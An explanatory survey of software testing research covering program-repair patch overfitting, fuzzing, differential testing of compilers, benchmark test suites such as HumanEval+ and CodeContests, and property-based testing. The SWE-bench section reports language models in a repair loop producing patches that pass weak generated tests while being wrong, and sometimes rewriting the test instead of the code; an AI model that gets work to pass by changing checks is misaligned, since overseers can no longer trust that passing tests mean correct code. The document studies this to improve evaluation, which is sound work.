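Iyengar also confirms that difficulty is uneven, in this case on mathematics problems. Llama-3-8B-Instruct solved an average problem 27% of the time. If all the problems were equally hard, ten tries would give at least one right answer on 96% of them. The model managed this on only 61%, because it almost never solved 44 of the 128 problems. Once a program has passed, more draws for the same problem cannot improve the odds. In Iyengar's simulations, a procedure that stopped at the first pass succeeded as often as one that used its whole budget, while using 5% to 25% less.

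### Automatic program repair

Researchers had met this problem years earlier in tools that repair programs automatically. Such a tool takes a faulty program and a test suite in which at least one test fails because of the fault. It then searches for a change to the code, called a patch, that makes every test pass.

GenProg, one of the first tools of this kind, used an evolutionary search. It located the statements most likely to be at fault, made many altered copies of the program using code from elsewhere in the same program, and ran the tests on each copy. The copies that passed more tests became the parents of the next generation, and the search ended when one passed them all. A later tool, RSRepair, searched the same set of changes at random and could do as well, so the evolutionary part may have mattered less than the requirement to pass the tests.

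In 2015 Qi and colleagues re-examined the patches produced by the repair tools GenProg, RSRepair and AE. According to Yu, Martinez and colleagues (2018), in *Alleviating Patch Overfitting with Automatic Test Generation*, the vast majority of these patches avoided the bug simply by deleting functionality. Ye, Martinez and Monperrus (2019), in *Automated Patch Assessment for Program Repair at Scale*, put the share of wrong patches at 92% to 98%, depending on the tool.

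The selection formula makes such figures less surprising. Correct patches are rare among all the changes a tool could try. If one candidate in 100,000 is correct and only one wrong candidate in 1,000 passes the tests, then about 99% of the accepted patches are wrong.

Smith and colleagues reached a similar conclusion the same year with a different method. They ran repair tools on student-written programs using one set of tests, then checked the patches against a second set that the tools had not used. Patches from GenProg and RSRepair often failed the second set.

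Later tools instead built patches by synthesis, which turns the tests into logical constraints and uses a solver to find an expression that satisfies them all. The patch is guaranteed to pass the tests, but the constraints don't cover any other input. In 2018, Le and colleagues found that 73% to 81% of patches for two collections of small C programs, IntroClass and CodeFlaws, were wrong. In an earlier study of real Java bugs, three tools produced patches for 47 bugs and correctly fixed nine.

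Ye and colleagues gathered 638 patches for Java bugs from 14 tools. Previous researchers had labelled 381 of them, or 60%, as wrong. Rates from different studies cover different tools, languages and bugs, so they do not show a steady improvement over time. The labels also contain errors, since they usually come from people reading the patches, often the same people who built the tool. For one bug in a charting library, three tools produced an identical patch. One team had called it correct, another had called it wrong and the third could not tell. After discussing it by email, the last two teams agreed that it was correct. Ye and colleagues also found ten wrong patches that their makers had labelled correct.

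Two patches from Xiong, Liu and colleagues (2018), in *Identifying Patch Correctness in Test-Based Program Repair*, show how a wrong one gets through. In the first, a chart-drawing method crashed when it had no data to draw. The tool jKali inserted this line at the top of the method:

`if (true) return;`

The method now never draws anything. The test that had been failing and a passing test for a similar case both checked only that drawing raised no error, so both passed. The tests tried suitable inputs but checked too little about the output.

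The second bug was in a method that replaces words in a text. It crashed when the list of words contained a missing entry, and the right repair is to skip that entry. The tool Nopol instead made the whole replacement loop run only when `repeat` was true, though that setting has nothing to do with missing entries. The patch passed because `repeat` was true in every test that had passed before and false in every test that had failed, and no text in the failing tests needed a replacement. Here the tests checked the output properly but used too few inputs.

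Xiong and colleagues built a filter for such patches. It assumes that a correct patch should change how a program runs on the failing tests and hardly change how it runs on the passing ones. The existing tests are enough to show that the jKali patch breaks this rule, because the passing test used to draw something and no longer does. The Nopol patch required new inputs, which they sorted into likely passes and likely failures by how closely each run resembled runs of the existing tests. On 139 patches, the filter blocked 56.3% of the wrong ones and none of the correct ones. Such a filter could help developers, since Xiong and colleagues cite a study in which people who received poor patches did worse at debugging than people who received none.

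### Incomplete fixes and new faults

Yu and colleagues describe two ways a patch can be wrong. It is an incomplete fix if it fixes the program's behavior on only some of the inputs it used to handle wrongly, and it introduces a regression if it makes the program fail on any input it used to handle correctly. Some patches do both.

One example is a function that should return x + 1 when x is between 1 and 7, and x - 1 otherwise. The faulty version gets 5, 6 and 7 wrong. A synthesis tool has to find the right condition, x > 0 and x < 8, but the condition it finds depends on which four inputs the tests use.

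| Inputs in the tests | Condition the tool may return | What is still wrong |
|---|---|---|
| 0, 1, 7, 8 | x > 0 and x < 8 | Nothing |
| 0, 1, 6, 8 | x > 0 and x < 7 | 7 is still wrong |
| 0, 1, 7, 10 | x > 0 and x < 10 | 8 and 9 are newly wrong |
| -1, 1, 6, 8 | x > -1 and x < 7 | 7 is still wrong and 0 is newly wrong |

All four suites are the same size, and each condition passes its own tests. Only the first suite tests the inputs next to both boundaries (0 and 1 at the lower end, 7 and 8 at the upper end).

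Generating more tests automatically requires an oracle, a way to determine the correct output for each input. The usual tools run the current program and record its output as the expected answer, but here the current program is the faulty one. The resulting tests protect against regressions on inputs the program handles correctly, but they require the wrong answer on inputs that trigger the bug. For this function at x = 5, a generated test would require 4, when the right answer is 6.

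Yu and colleagues tried to separate the two kinds by adding generated tests one at a time. They kept a test if the repair tool could still find a patch with it included. Otherwise, they assumed the test contradicted the handwritten ones and dropped it. They ran the method with Nopol on 224 real Java bugs. It reduced regressions for 16 of the 19 bugs whose original patches had introduced them, and it did not break any patch that was already correct. It did very little for incomplete fixes.

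They argue that this limit applies to any method of this kind, whatever rule it uses to sort the tests. The only generated tests that cover the buggy inputs have wrong expected answers, so the correct behavior on those inputs has to come from another source. One possible source is the bug report, which language models can read.

### Refining patches against generated tests

Ahmed, Ganhotra and colleagues (2026), in *Investigating Test Overfitting on SWE-bench*, studied a system that works from a description of an issue. They used 449 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, each with a description and the code from before the developers' fix. One tool, Agentless, wrote a patch. Another, e-Otter++, used the description to write a test meant to fail on the old code and pass on a correct fix. Both tools ran on the same language model, either Claude 3.7 Sonnet or GPT-4o. The researchers then ran the developers'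 hidden tests and the project's existing tests on each patch, and counted a patch as overfitted if it passed the generated test but failed any of these other tests.

Of the 229 Claude patches that passed the generated test at the first attempt, 50 (21.8%) were overfitted. For GPT-4o, 58 of 176 (33.0%) were. Nobody had yet used the tests to change the patches, so these errors come from weak tests and weak patches alone. The same model also wrote both the patch and the test, and may have misread the issue in the same way both times.

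If the patch failed the generated test, a language model read the test, the output of the runs and the changed code, and decided whether the code or the test was at fault. The system rewrote the one at fault and ran the test again, up to 15 times. When a revision still did not pass, the system kept it only if it scored higher. A third of the score depended on whether the test failed on the old code, a third on whether it passed on the new code, and a third on the share of changed lines that the test ran.

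With Claude, this loop started with 220 failing patches and got 22 of them to pass the tests, but 14 of those 22 were wrong. Adding these patches to the earlier total raised the overfitting rate from 21.8% to 25.5%. With GPT-4o, 13 of 22 newly passing patches were wrong, and the rate rose from 33.0% to 35.9%.

Claude's 22 successes included eight correct patches, but one of these had already been correct before the revision, and the loop turned two other correct patches into wrong ones, so the net gain was five tasks out of 220. Models mostly changed the code and left the test alone, though Claude rewrote the test in four of its 22 successes and GPT-4o in six.

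For example, one Django issue was that the admin pages displayed stored JSON, a common text format, in Python's notation, with single quotation marks instead of double ones. The revised patch converted the value to JSON and, if the conversion failed, displayed Django's placeholder for an empty field. It passed the generated test, which checked one simple value. The hidden test includes a value that cannot be converted and expects the page to show it unchanged, but the patch shows the placeholder instead.

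Ahmed and colleagues checked whether the problem came from the model tailoring its code to a test it could read. In one version they withheld the test but still gave the model extra details, such as the line that seemed to be at fault. In another they told it little more than that the test had failed.

| What the model saw | Claude 3.7 Sonnet: wrong among newly passing | GPT-4o: wrong among newly passing |
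|---|---|---|
| The test and extra details | 14 of 22 (64%) | 13 of 22 (59%) |
| Extra details only | 13 of 18 (72%) | 12 of 17 (71%) |
| Neither | 8 of 14 (57%) | 11 of 16 (69%) |

Hiding the test reduced the number of patches that passed, including correct ones, but barely changed the share of passing patches that were wrong. The counts are too small to rank the rows, but reading the test does not appear to have been the main problem. Selection alone would produce a similar pattern, since the loop works only on tasks where the first patch failed, and those are harder on average. Wrong patches are common on hard tasks, and repeated tries against a weak test will find one that passes.

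Hidden tests can be at fault too. By the earlier estimate, 23% of the tasks in SWE-bench Verified have tests that require more than the task description does, so some of these "wrong" patches were probably reasonable. Ahmed and colleagues did not try to separate bad patches from bad tests, because that would mean reading each case by hand. They did find that lower coverage may be a warning sign of overfitting. The generated tests ran an average of 95% of the changed lines in patches that also passed the hidden tests, and 90% in overfitted ones.

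In their last experiment, they gave the model the developers' hidden tests, as if somebody had written perfect tests before the code. Overfitting now meant passing those tests but breaking something else in the project. It fell to 13 of 223 patches (5.8%) for Claude and 22 of 194 (11.3%) for GPT-4o. Yet Claude solved only 14 more tasks, about 3% of the 449, and still could not solve most of the tasks it had failed before.

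Regressions like those in the 13 and 22 overfitted patches are hard for a tool to avoid, even though the existing tests come with the project. A fix sometimes has to change old behaviour, which should make some of the old tests fail. The tool can run all of them, but it has no list of which ones should still pass.

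## Fuzzing and differential testing

Stronger tests need inputs that the programmer did not think of and the right answer for each one. Fuzzing generates the inputs, often millions of them, and differential testing gets the answers by running a second program on the same inputs.

### How a fuzzer works

The simplest fuzzers feed a program random bytes and wait for it to crash. Most random bytes fail the first check that a program makes, such as whether a file looks like an image at all, so little of the code ever runs. A coverage-guided fuzzer gets further by recording which parts of the code each input runs. Böhme (2018), in *STADS*, describes a widely used one, American Fuzzy Lop (AFL), which works like this:

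1. The tester supplies a few valid inputs as seeds. For an image reader, these would be small image files.
2. A special compiler adds code to the program that records the path each run takes through it.
3. The fuzzer picks an input from its pool and changes it at random places, for instance by flipping a bit or repeating a block of bytes.
4. It runs the program on the changed input.
5. If the run takes a path that no earlier run took, the fuzzer adds the input to the pool.
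6. If the program crashes or exceeds a time limit, the fuzzer saves the input for the tester. Either way, it returns to step 3.

In one of Böhme's experiments, AFL ran an image library on 63.6 million inputs in 12 hours, or nearly 1,500 a second.

Keeping the inputs that reach new code makes the search far quicker. Suppose a program crashes when its four-byte input spells FUZZ, and it checks the letters one at a time. A random input has one chance in 4.3 billion of causing the crash. A fuzzer that changes one random byte of the latest input it kept gets the next letter right about once in 1,024 tries, because it has to pick the right place out of four and the right value out of 256. Each correct letter reaches new code, so the fuzzer keeps that input and finds the whole word in about 4,100 tries. If the program compares all four bytes in a single step, a partly correct input reaches no new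 code and the advantage disappears.

A fuzzer has no specification to check results against, so on its own it can detect only failures that would be wrong in any program: crashes, hangs and, with extra tools, memory errors. If a program returns a wrong number and exits normally, the fuzzer records nothing. A C program that reads past the end of an array may continue with a meaningless value. AddressSanitizer, a tool that adds checks to memory accesses, stops the program at that read, and the fuzzer records a crash.

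### Wrong answers and a second program

A fuzzer that tests the three programs for the largest product, starting from the four handwritten test lists, soon deletes a number from [1, 1] and runs the programs on [1]. Both `two_largest` and `right` crash because they ask for a second number. These crashes are false alarms, since the task promises at least two numbers. The worst of the three programs, `table`, returns 0 on [1] and never crashes, so it looks the best. Coverage does not help either, because none of the programs has a branch and every valid list runs the same code.

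Detecting the wrong answers takes an oracle, and a second program can serve as one. For this task a slow, simple program is easy to write:

```python
def every_pair(xs):
    return max(xs[i] * xs[j]
               for i in range(len(xs)) for j in range(i))
```

The brute-force version tries every pair, so it is hard to get wrong, and its slowness doesn't matter on short lists. On lists of three whole numbers from -10 to 10, `table` gives a different answer from the brute-force version 93% of the time, `two_largest` does so 46% of the time, and `right` never does.

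Differential testing can fail in two ways. If whoever wrote the second program also forgot about negative numbers, both programs give the same wrong answer. If the specification doesn't define the output for an input, as with one-number lists, two correct programs may give different answers. Somebody has to examine each difference or exclude such inputs from the tests.

The method also needs inputs that trigger the fault. The version of `right` that returns 7 for [100, 200] would disagree with `every_pair` only on that list.

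### Random programs for C compilers

Compilers suit differential testing well, because several teams have written compilers for the same language and there is no simple reference to check them against. Yang, Chen and colleagues (2011), in *Finding and Understanding Bugs in C Compilers*, built Csmith, a tool that writes random C programs. They compiled each program with several compilers, ran the results and compared a checksum of the program's global variables. If the checksums differ, at least one compiler is wrong, and with three or more compilers a majority vote shows which one is probably wrong.

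The difficulty is generating random programs that have only one correct result. The C standard of the time leaves the effect of 191 kinds of operation undefined, such as adding past the largest signed integer, and lets the compiler choose between several behaviours in 52 other cases. A program that includes any of these could produce different outputs without any compiler being wrong. Csmith therefore wraps risky arithmetic in checks, tracks where each pointer might point, and discards any fragment that could break the rules. About 10% of its programs never seemed to finish, so Yang and colleagues used time limits for those.

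"Finding and Understanding Bugs in C Compilers" describes three years of testing that led to reports of more than 325 previously unknown bugs in 11 compilers. Every compiler tested crashed on some valid program and silently produced wrong code for another. The version of GCC in a 2008 release of Ubuntu Linux, for example, compiled a function that checks whether 1 is greater than 255 so that it returned true. GCC's developers gave 25 of the reports their highest priority, which blocks a release.

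Yang and colleagues found that adding Csmith's programs to the large existing test suites for GCC and LLVM, another major compiler, hardly increased the share of compiler code that the tests ran. The random programs still exposed bugs that the suites had missed, which suggests that many of the bugs were in code the old tests already ran. Csmith's programs differed from those tests mainly in how they combined language features.

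Majority voting works only if compilers rarely make the same mistake. Yang and colleagues never saw two unrelated compilers give the same wrong output for a Csmith program, whereas Knight and Leveson found many shared errors among their 27 versions of one program. Yang and colleagues suspect that compilers share fewer errors because most of the bugs are in stages that work on an internal form of the program, which differs from compiler to compiler. They also point out that they would not have noticed an error that every compiler made.

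### Bugs around a proof

One of the 11 compilers was CompCert, whose developers had used machine-checked proofs to show that its main stages preserve a program's meaning. Csmith still found programs that it compiled incorrectly. The first involved the expression `-1 <= (1 && x)`. The right-hand side can only be 0 or 1, so the result should always be 1, but the compiled code returned 0. This bug and five others like it were in the unproved front end, the part that first processes the source code. Partly in response, CompCert's main developer extended the proofs to cover more of the front end.

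Another two bugs came from a gap in the proofs' assumptions. CompCert generated a PowerPC instruction with the number -44,432 in a field whose minimum is -32,768. The formal description of the PowerPC processor omitted this limit because the developers assumed that the assembler, the next tool in the chain, would reject such numbers. The assembler did reject them, so the mistake never reached a running program.

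Csmith found optimiser bugs in every other compiler it tested, but none in CompCert. Yang and colleagues spent about six years of processor time testing CompCert's development version of early 2011 and found no case where it generated wrong code. It was the only compiler they tested with that result. This is strong evidence that CompCert's correctness proofs worked where they applied, although it covers only the kinds of program that Csmith generates. At the time, those programs had no strings, floating-point numbers, recursion or dynamic memory.

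### What a clean fuzzing campaign supports

The 3/n rule estimates how high the failure rate could still be after a long run of random tests without failures. For fuzzing, Böhme approaches the same question with a method from ecology. If an ecologist catching insects in a rainforest has seen many species only once, plenty more are probably still unseen. Each fuzzing input is like a caught insect, and its species is the path it takes through the program, together with whether it crashes.

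The Good-Turing estimate turns this into a number. If f1 is the number of paths that exactly one input has taken, and n is the number of inputs so far, then the chance that the next input takes a new path is about

f1 / n

To see why, suppose that each input is an independent draw and takes path i with probability p_i. The expected number of paths that appear exactly once in n draws is the sum over all paths of n × p_i × (1 - p_i)^(n-1). Dividing by n leaves the sum of p_i × (1 - p_i)^(n-1), which is the chance that the last draw takes a path that none of the earlier n - 1 draws took. A tester can divide the number of paths seen exactly once by n without knowing how many paths exist or how likely each one is.

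Böhme ran AFL on libjpeg-turbo, an image library that many browsers use, with AddressSanitizer switched on.

| Time | Inputs tried | Paths taken by exactly one input | Estimated chance that the next input takes a new path |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 hours | 63.6 million | 447 | 1 in 142,000 |
| 24 hours | 124.8 million | 95 | 1 in 1.3 million |

Over the next six days, AFL found about 300 more paths in about 850 million inputs, or one for every 2.8 million. This is consistent with an estimated rate of 1 in 1.3 million that keeps falling.

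The fuzzer found no crashes all week. A first crash would count as something new, so the Good-Turing estimate is also an upper bound on the chance that the next input causes one. This bound is loose for crashes. If the inputs were independent draws, the 3/n rule would give a tighter one of about 1 in 42 million after 24 hours. Good-Turing is more useful for judging how much of the program's behaviour the fuzzer has not yet reached, including paths that might lead to a wrong answer without a crash.

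*Assessing Reliability of Statistical Maximum Coverage Estimators in Fuzzing* (2025) explains that both calculations assume the inputs are independent draws from a fixed distribution. AFL breaks this assumption because each input it keeps changes what it tries next. In Böhme's run, fuzzing had reached 70.5% of the library's statements after ten minutes. A related formula predicted 71.7% after 15 minutes, but the actual figure was 83.3%.

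Estimates of the total number of paths also changed over time. The formula adds f1² / (2 × f2) to the number already found, where f2 is the number of paths taken by exactly two inputs. It gives about 6,370 paths after 12 hours and about 5,200 after 24 hours, but AFL had found 5,392 by the end of the week.

Böhme tested the estimates on six programs, with 8.2 months of fuzzing in total, and found them reasonably accurate despite AFL's changing behaviour. But *Large-Scale Empirical Analysis of Continuous Fuzzing* (2025) cites a later study that found existing methods significantly underestimate the remaining risk with fuzzers whose behaviour changes in this way. It seems safest to treat a Good-Turing figure from such a fuzzer as optimistic.

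The estimate also doesn't cover inputs that the fuzzer could never produce from its seeds. *Assurances in Software Testing* (2018) limits it to an attacker with similar or fewer resources and a fuzzer that is no more efficient. The estimate doesn't apply to an attacker who reads the code. It also doesn't cover wrong answers that the program returns without crashing, unless the tester adds an oracle to detect them.

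### EvalPlus

Liu and colleagues used generated inputs and a reference program to check code written by language models. Their tool, EvalPlus, extends an existing benchmark, and they first used it on HumanEval.

For each problem, EvalPlus shows ChatGPT the reference solution and some existing test inputs and asks for difficult or unusual new ones, which gives about 30 seeds. A model can follow rules that random changes would break, such as that a text must read the same backwards, but it is too slow and expensive to write thousands of inputs. EvalPlus therefore makes the rest by type-aware mutation, which changes a value according to its type. It adds or subtracts 1 from a whole number, removes or repeats part of a text, and removes, repeats or changes an item in a list. It adds each new input to the pool and can mutate it again.

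Two such steps are enough to expose the bug in `two_largest`. Removing the 3 from [-2, 3, 4] gives [-2, 4], and repeating the -2 gives [-2, -2, 4]. The right answer is 4, but `two_largest` returns -8. A fuzzer that kept only inputs reaching new code would have discarded [-2, 4], but EvalPlus keeps every valid input.

To decide what is valid, Liu and colleagues wrote conditions for 83 of the problems, such as `n > 0`, and EvalPlus drops any input that breaks them. It then runs the model's code and the reference solution on each remaining input and compares the results. That makes the reference solution critical. Liu and colleagues rewrote all 164 of HumanEval's reference solutions after finding defects in 18 of them. Five missed unusual cases such as an empty list, ten had faulty logic, and three were too slow. One was supposed to check dates, and it contained this line:

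`if month in [4,6,9,11] and day < 1 or day > 30:`

Python applies `and` before `or`, so the line rejects the 31st of every month, including December 31. HumanEval's original tests did not catch this error. Differential testing against a reference with such an error would reject correct programs and accept any that shared the mistake.

The new benchmark, HumanEval+, has an average of 764 tests per problem, 80 times as many as before. Liu and colleagues used it to test 26 models, and reported scores as pass@k. This is the chance that at least one of k programs that a model writes for a problem passes its tests, averaged over all problems. If a model writes n programs for a problem and c of them pass, the chance that a random k of the n include a passing one is

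1 - C(n - c, k) / C(n, k)

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b things from a. If 20 of 200 programs pass, pass@1 is 10% and pass@10 is 66%. A high pass@100 is useful only to somebody who can tell which of the hundred programs is right.

Almost every score fell under the new tests. The largest drops, relative to a model's original score, were 19.3% for pass@1, 24.9% for pass@10 and 28.9% for pass@100. When each model wrote one program per problem, always choosing the most likely next token, CodeGen-16B's score fell from 32.9% to 26.8%, a drop of 6.1 percentage points, or 18.5% of its original score. GPT-4's score fell 12.2 points, from 88.4% to 76.2%.

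The ranking of some models also changed. On the original HumanEval tests, WizardCoder-CodeLlama tied with ChatGPT at 73.2% and Phind-CodeLlama scored 71.3%. On HumanEval+, Phind-CodeLlama scored 67.1%, WizardCoder-CodeLlama 64.6% and ChatGPT 63.4%. With 164 problems, Phind-CodeLlama's lead over ChatGPT is six problems and WizardCoder-CodeLlama's is two. The size of the drops in score is therefore a firmer result than the new order, which is not much more certain than the old one.

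Running 764 tests on every program is slow, so Liu and colleagues looked for a small subset that would catch nearly as much. Starting from a list of what the full suite achieves, they repeatedly added the test that covered the most remaining items. They tried three lists: the branches of the reference solution that the tests run, the deliberately faulty copies of it (mutants) that they detect, and the wrong model-written programs that they reject, excluding programs from the model being scored.

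| Tests | Average per problem | GPT-4 | ChatGPT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original HumanEval | 9.6 | 88.4% | 73.2% |
| Chosen to run the same branches | 11.3 | 86.0% | 71.3% |
| Chosen to detect the same mutants | 11.4 | 82.9% | 69.5% |
| Chosen to reject other models' wrong programs | 13.8 | 78.7% | 65.2% |
| All three combined | 16.1 | 78.0% | 65.2% |
| HumanEval+ | 764.1 | 76.2% | 63.4% |

About four extra tests per problem, if they are based on other models' mistakes, catch most of the faulty code that the other 750 catch. Such a small suite may become less effective as models change.

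These scores date from 2023, and newer models have replaced all those in the table. MBPP+, which extends the MBPP problems in the same way, was only planned then. Comparisons of leading models now rely more on larger tasks, such as fixing issues in real repositories. The extended suites are still useful as a stricter check on the original tests, which is how Stroebl and colleagues used them.

### Contest problems

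Programming contests provide harder problems, and their websites judge each submission on hidden tests. Researchers cannot always get those tests. Codeforces, one of the largest sites, truncates tests longer than about 400 characters. *Competition-Level Code Generation with AlphaCode* (2022), which introduced DeepMind's contest-solving system, measured how this affects datasets. For each dataset, the researchers took 50 problems that one of their smaller models had apparently solved and read one accepted program per problem.

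| Dataset | Tests per problem | Accepted programs that were wrong | Wrong or too slow |
|---|---|---|---|
| APPS | 21.0 | 60% | 70% |
| HumanEval | 7.8 | 30% | not measured |
| CodeContests, before extra tests | 12.4 | 62% | 88% |
| CodeContests, final version | 203.7 | 4% | 46% |

DeepMind built the CodeContests dataset for AlphaCode. To make extra tests, it changed existing test inputs at random and ran 30 correct solutions on each new input. It kept an input only if all 30 solutions gave the same output, which is differential testing with 30 references. It also dropped problems from the evaluation data if a program could pass by always printing the same answer.

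The 4% is two programs out of 50, so the true rate could plausibly be from 0.5% to 14%. The comparison between datasets is also uneven, because the model had up to a million attempts at each CodeContests problem and only 200 at each HumanEval problem, which probably makes CodeContests look worse than it is. Even after the extra tests, nearly half of the accepted programs were wrong or too slow, mostly too slow.

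The extra tests created a different problem by rejecting some correct programs. *Large Language Monkeys* (2024) ran CodeContests' own correct solutions through the benchmark's tests. For 35 of the 122 test problems with Python 3 solutions, the tests rejected at least one correct solution. Some of these problems have several right answers, but the tests accept only one. In others, a random change had produced an invalid input, such as a zero where the problem requires a positive number.

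Wang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *CodeContests+*, checked the whole dataset and found that only 67.1% of its 1.18 million generated tests were valid. They also ran the tests on 1.72 million submissions that the contest sites had already judged. On more than 4,000 of 10,166 problems, the tests rejected at least 90% of the correct submissions. Such tests reject nearly every wrong program only because they reject nearly every program.

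Their replacement uses a language model to write programs instead of individual tests. One program generates inputs, with settings for size and awkward cases, and another checks that each input obeys the problem's rules. A third judges outputs, so problems with several right answers can accept any of them. The smallest version of the new dataset has 25 tests per problem, compared with 101 in CodeContests, but it has over 80% more problems whose tests reliably judge both right and wrong submissions.

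*CodeHacker* (Shi, Yin and colleagues, 2026) went further by writing tests against particular programs. The idea comes from Codeforces, where contestants can "hack" an accepted submission by finding an input that breaks it. *Codehacks* (2025) collects such inputs, each of which exposes an error that the site's tests had missed. In CodeHacker, a language model reads a submission, runs small experiments on it and writes a program that generates an input to break it. An attack counts only if the input obeys the problem's rules, a known correct solution handles it, and the submission fails on it.

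One type of attack targets programs that compare texts by a short numerical fingerprint, called a hash. The tool constructs two different texts with the same hash, so the program treats them as equal. Random inputs would hardly ever produce such a pair. Only about 0.4% of submissions were open to this attack, but it worked on all of them.

Shi and colleagues compared the test suites on 2,000 problems. CodeContests' tests caught 76% to 78% of wrong submissions, depending on the type of problem, and CodeContests+'s tests caught 84% to 86%. Adding the targeted tests raised the rate to 96% and barely changed the share of correct submissions that passed. The 96% probably overstates how well the tests would do on new programs, since Shi and colleagues wrote the targeted tests to break specific submissions like these.

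A catch rate of 76% to 78% is consistent with the 4% in the AlphaCode table because the catch rate is the share of wrong programs that were caught, and the 4% is the share of passing programs that are wrong. The studies also used different problems, and one tested programs written by people while the other tested programs written by a model.

Recent models' pass@1 scores fell modestly, by 1.7 to 3.5 points, with the largest fall for the weakest model, Qwen3-32B without its reasoning mode. GPT-5-Mini went from 0.2 points behind Gemini-3.0-Flash to 0.2 points ahead, a difference too small to rank them. Even the best model at breaking programs, DeepSeek V3.2, found a failing input for only 65% of the submissions it attacked, and for only 24% without its reasoning mode.

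## Property-based testing

Differential testing needs a second program that computes the right answer, and often nobody has one. Property-based testing instead checks the output against a rule that every correct output must obey. For example, if a program is meant to find the largest product of two numbers in a long list, a tester who doesn't know the answer can still check that no pair has a larger product than the one the program returned.

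### From a rule to a failing list

*QuickCheck* (Claessen and Hughes, 2000) introduced property-based testing with a tool of about 300 lines for Haskell. Hypothesis, a popular Python library, works in much the same way. The tester writes a property, which is a condition that the output must meet, and a generator, which draws random inputs. The library then runs the program on 100 of these inputs by default and checks the property each time. If a check fails, the library shrinks the input by looking for a simpler one that still fails.

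Here are two properties for the largest-product task in Hypothesis. The name `largest_product` stands for whichever program is under test.

```python
from hypothesis import given, strategies as st

number_lists = st.lists(st.integers(), min_size=2)

@given(number_lists)
def test_no_pair_is_larger(xs):
    best = largest_product(xs)
    for i in range(len(xs)):
        for j in range(i):
            assert best >= xs[i] * xs[j]

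@given(number_lists)
def test_negation(xs):
    assert largest_product(xs) == largest_product([-x for x in xs])
```

The generator, `number_lists`, draws lists of two or more whole numbers. The two tests contain no expected answers. The pair test checks that no pair in the list has a larger product than the program's answer. The negation test checks that negating the whole list doesn't change the answer, because two numbers have the same product if both change sign.

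Running the same code on many values can expose faults that a test of a single value misses. *Teralizer* (2025) gives the example of an absolute value function with the condition `x >= 0` changed to `x == 0`. A test that the absolute value of 0 is 0 still passes, but a property test soon tries a positive number and gets a negative result.

The program `two_largest` quickly fails the pair test. Suppose that it fails on [-8, 3, -5, 2], where it returns 6 and the right answer is 40. Shrinking tries simpler lists and keeps each one that still fails. One possible sequence is as follows:

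| List tried | `two_largest` returns | Right answer | Next step |
|---|---|---|---|
| [-8, -5, 2] | -10 | 40 | Keep this list |
| [-8, -5] | 40 | 40 | Go back |
| [-8, -5, 0] | 0 | 40 | Keep this list |
| [-1, -5, 0] | 0 | 5 | Keep this list |
| [-1, 0, 0] | 0 | 0 | Go back |
| [-1, -1, 0] | 0 | 1 | Keep this list |

No simpler list fails, because deleting a number leaves a single pair, which the program handles correctly, and changing either -1 to 0 makes the right answer 0, which the program also returns. The programmer gets a list of two negative numbers and a zero, which makes the mistake easy to find.

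The first version of QuickCheck reported failing inputs without shrinking them. Andy Gill, who used it to develop a text-formatting library, found that these inputs were sometimes too large to understand, so he extended the tool to look for smaller ones. QuickCheck already started with small inputs and gradually increased their size, which also made it more likely that a failing input would be small.

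The negation test checks a metamorphic relation, a property that connects the outputs of two or more runs. On lists of three whole numbers from -10 to 10, `two_largest` fails the negation test 93% of the time and the pair test only 46%. Each negation check runs the program on two lists, and either can trigger the fault. However, a failure doesn't show which output is wrong. For example, the program correctly returns 1 for [0, 1, 1] but gives the wrong answer for [0, -1, -1].

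### Wrong programs that satisfy the property

This program passes both tests on every possible list:

```python
def squares(xs):
    return sum(x * x for x in xs)
```

The product of two numbers is never larger than the sum of their squares, and squaring removes the signs. But the answer is wrong for every list that contains a nonzero number. The first handwritten test case fails because [3, 5, 2] gives 38 instead of 15.

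A third property would fix this by requiring the answer to be the product of some pair in the list. A pair's product that is at least as large as every other pair's must be the largest. For most programs, testers can't write a complete set of properties, so they check several partial ones. Each common kind of property misses different wrong programs.

| Kind of property | Example | A wrong program that passes |
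|---|---|---|
| Round trip | Decompressing a compressed file gives back the original | A compressor and a decompressor that both return their input unchanged |
| Invariant | The output of a sorting program is in ascending order | A sorting program that always returns an empty list |
| Comparison with a slow correct version | The program agrees with `every_pair` | A program with the same mistake as the slow version |
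| Metamorphic relation | Negating every number leaves the largest product unchanged | `table`, which returns 0 for almost every list and its negation |

Testing a second property can catch a bug that the first one misses. *PBT-Bench* (Jing, Wang and colleagues, 2026) includes a sorting program that splits a list around one of its numbers, the pivot, and loses any other number equal to it. The output is always in order, so the invariant in the table holds. A second property, that the output contains the same numbers as the input, including repeats, fails on [0, 0].

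Agreement with a slow version is the strongest of these properties when the slow version is right, because it checks the whole answer. Claessen and Hughes tested it on two programs that check whether a set of logical statements contradicts itself. They found three bugs, all caused by unwritten assumptions about the input.

The slow version has to be simpler than the program under test. In slides on writing properties, Hughes considers a function that reverses a list. A property that predicts its exact output needs a second function for reversing lists, which is no easier to write and likely to contain the same mistakes. *How to Specify It!* (Hughes, 2020) compares five other ways of writing properties on an example with eight buggy variants.

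### Properties that are false

The largest product of two numbers in a list is never negative if the list has three or more numbers, because at least two of them are both non-negative or both negative. But the only product in [-1, 1] is -1. If a tester assumed that the largest product is never negative for any list, the correct program `right` would fail the test, and a programmer who trusted the property might break `right` by changing it to return 0.

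Claessen and Hughes made this kind of mistake when testing a program that finds what to substitute for the variables in two expressions to make them equal. They found errors in their properties but none in the program. One property claimed that applying a substitution twice gives the same result as applying it once, which is false if the substitution is circular, for example if it replaces x with an expression that contains x. Writing the properties correctly may have taken more work than writing the program.

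A property can also be reasonable without being something the program promises. *Agentic Property-Based Testing* (Maaz, DeVoe and colleagues, 2025) describes an agent that wrote a test requiring the `easter()` function in a Python date library to return a Sunday. For some input years, the function returned another day. The maintainers replied that this was intended, because the function can also use the older Julian calendar, but they agreed that it was confusing.

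### Inputs the generator never draws

If `number_lists` drew only non-negative numbers, `two_largest` would always pass the pair test. The negation test would still catch the bug, because it also runs `two_largest` on the negated list. `two_largest` returns 6 for [1, 2, 3] but 2 for [-1, -2, -3].

Generators can also leave out important inputs without the tester noticing. Claessen and Hughes tested a function that inserts a number into a sorted list. QuickCheck drew random lists and discarded the unsorted ones. This left mostly short lists, because a list of one number is always sorted, while a random list of five different numbers has a 1 in 120 chance of being sorted. Of 100 tests, 49 inserted into an empty list, 32 into a list of one number and 19 into a longer list.

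In the substitution program, more than 95% of the tests that met a similar condition were trivial. Claessen and Hughes warn that passing large numbers of such tests can give a "false sense of security". They wrote generators that build suitable inputs directly, which cut the trivial cases to between 20% and 25%.

After 100 clean runs, the 3/n rule gives an upper limit of about 3% on the failure rate. For a property test, that is the rate at which the program breaks the property on inputs from this generator, not the rate at which it is wrong in use, as in the `squares` example.

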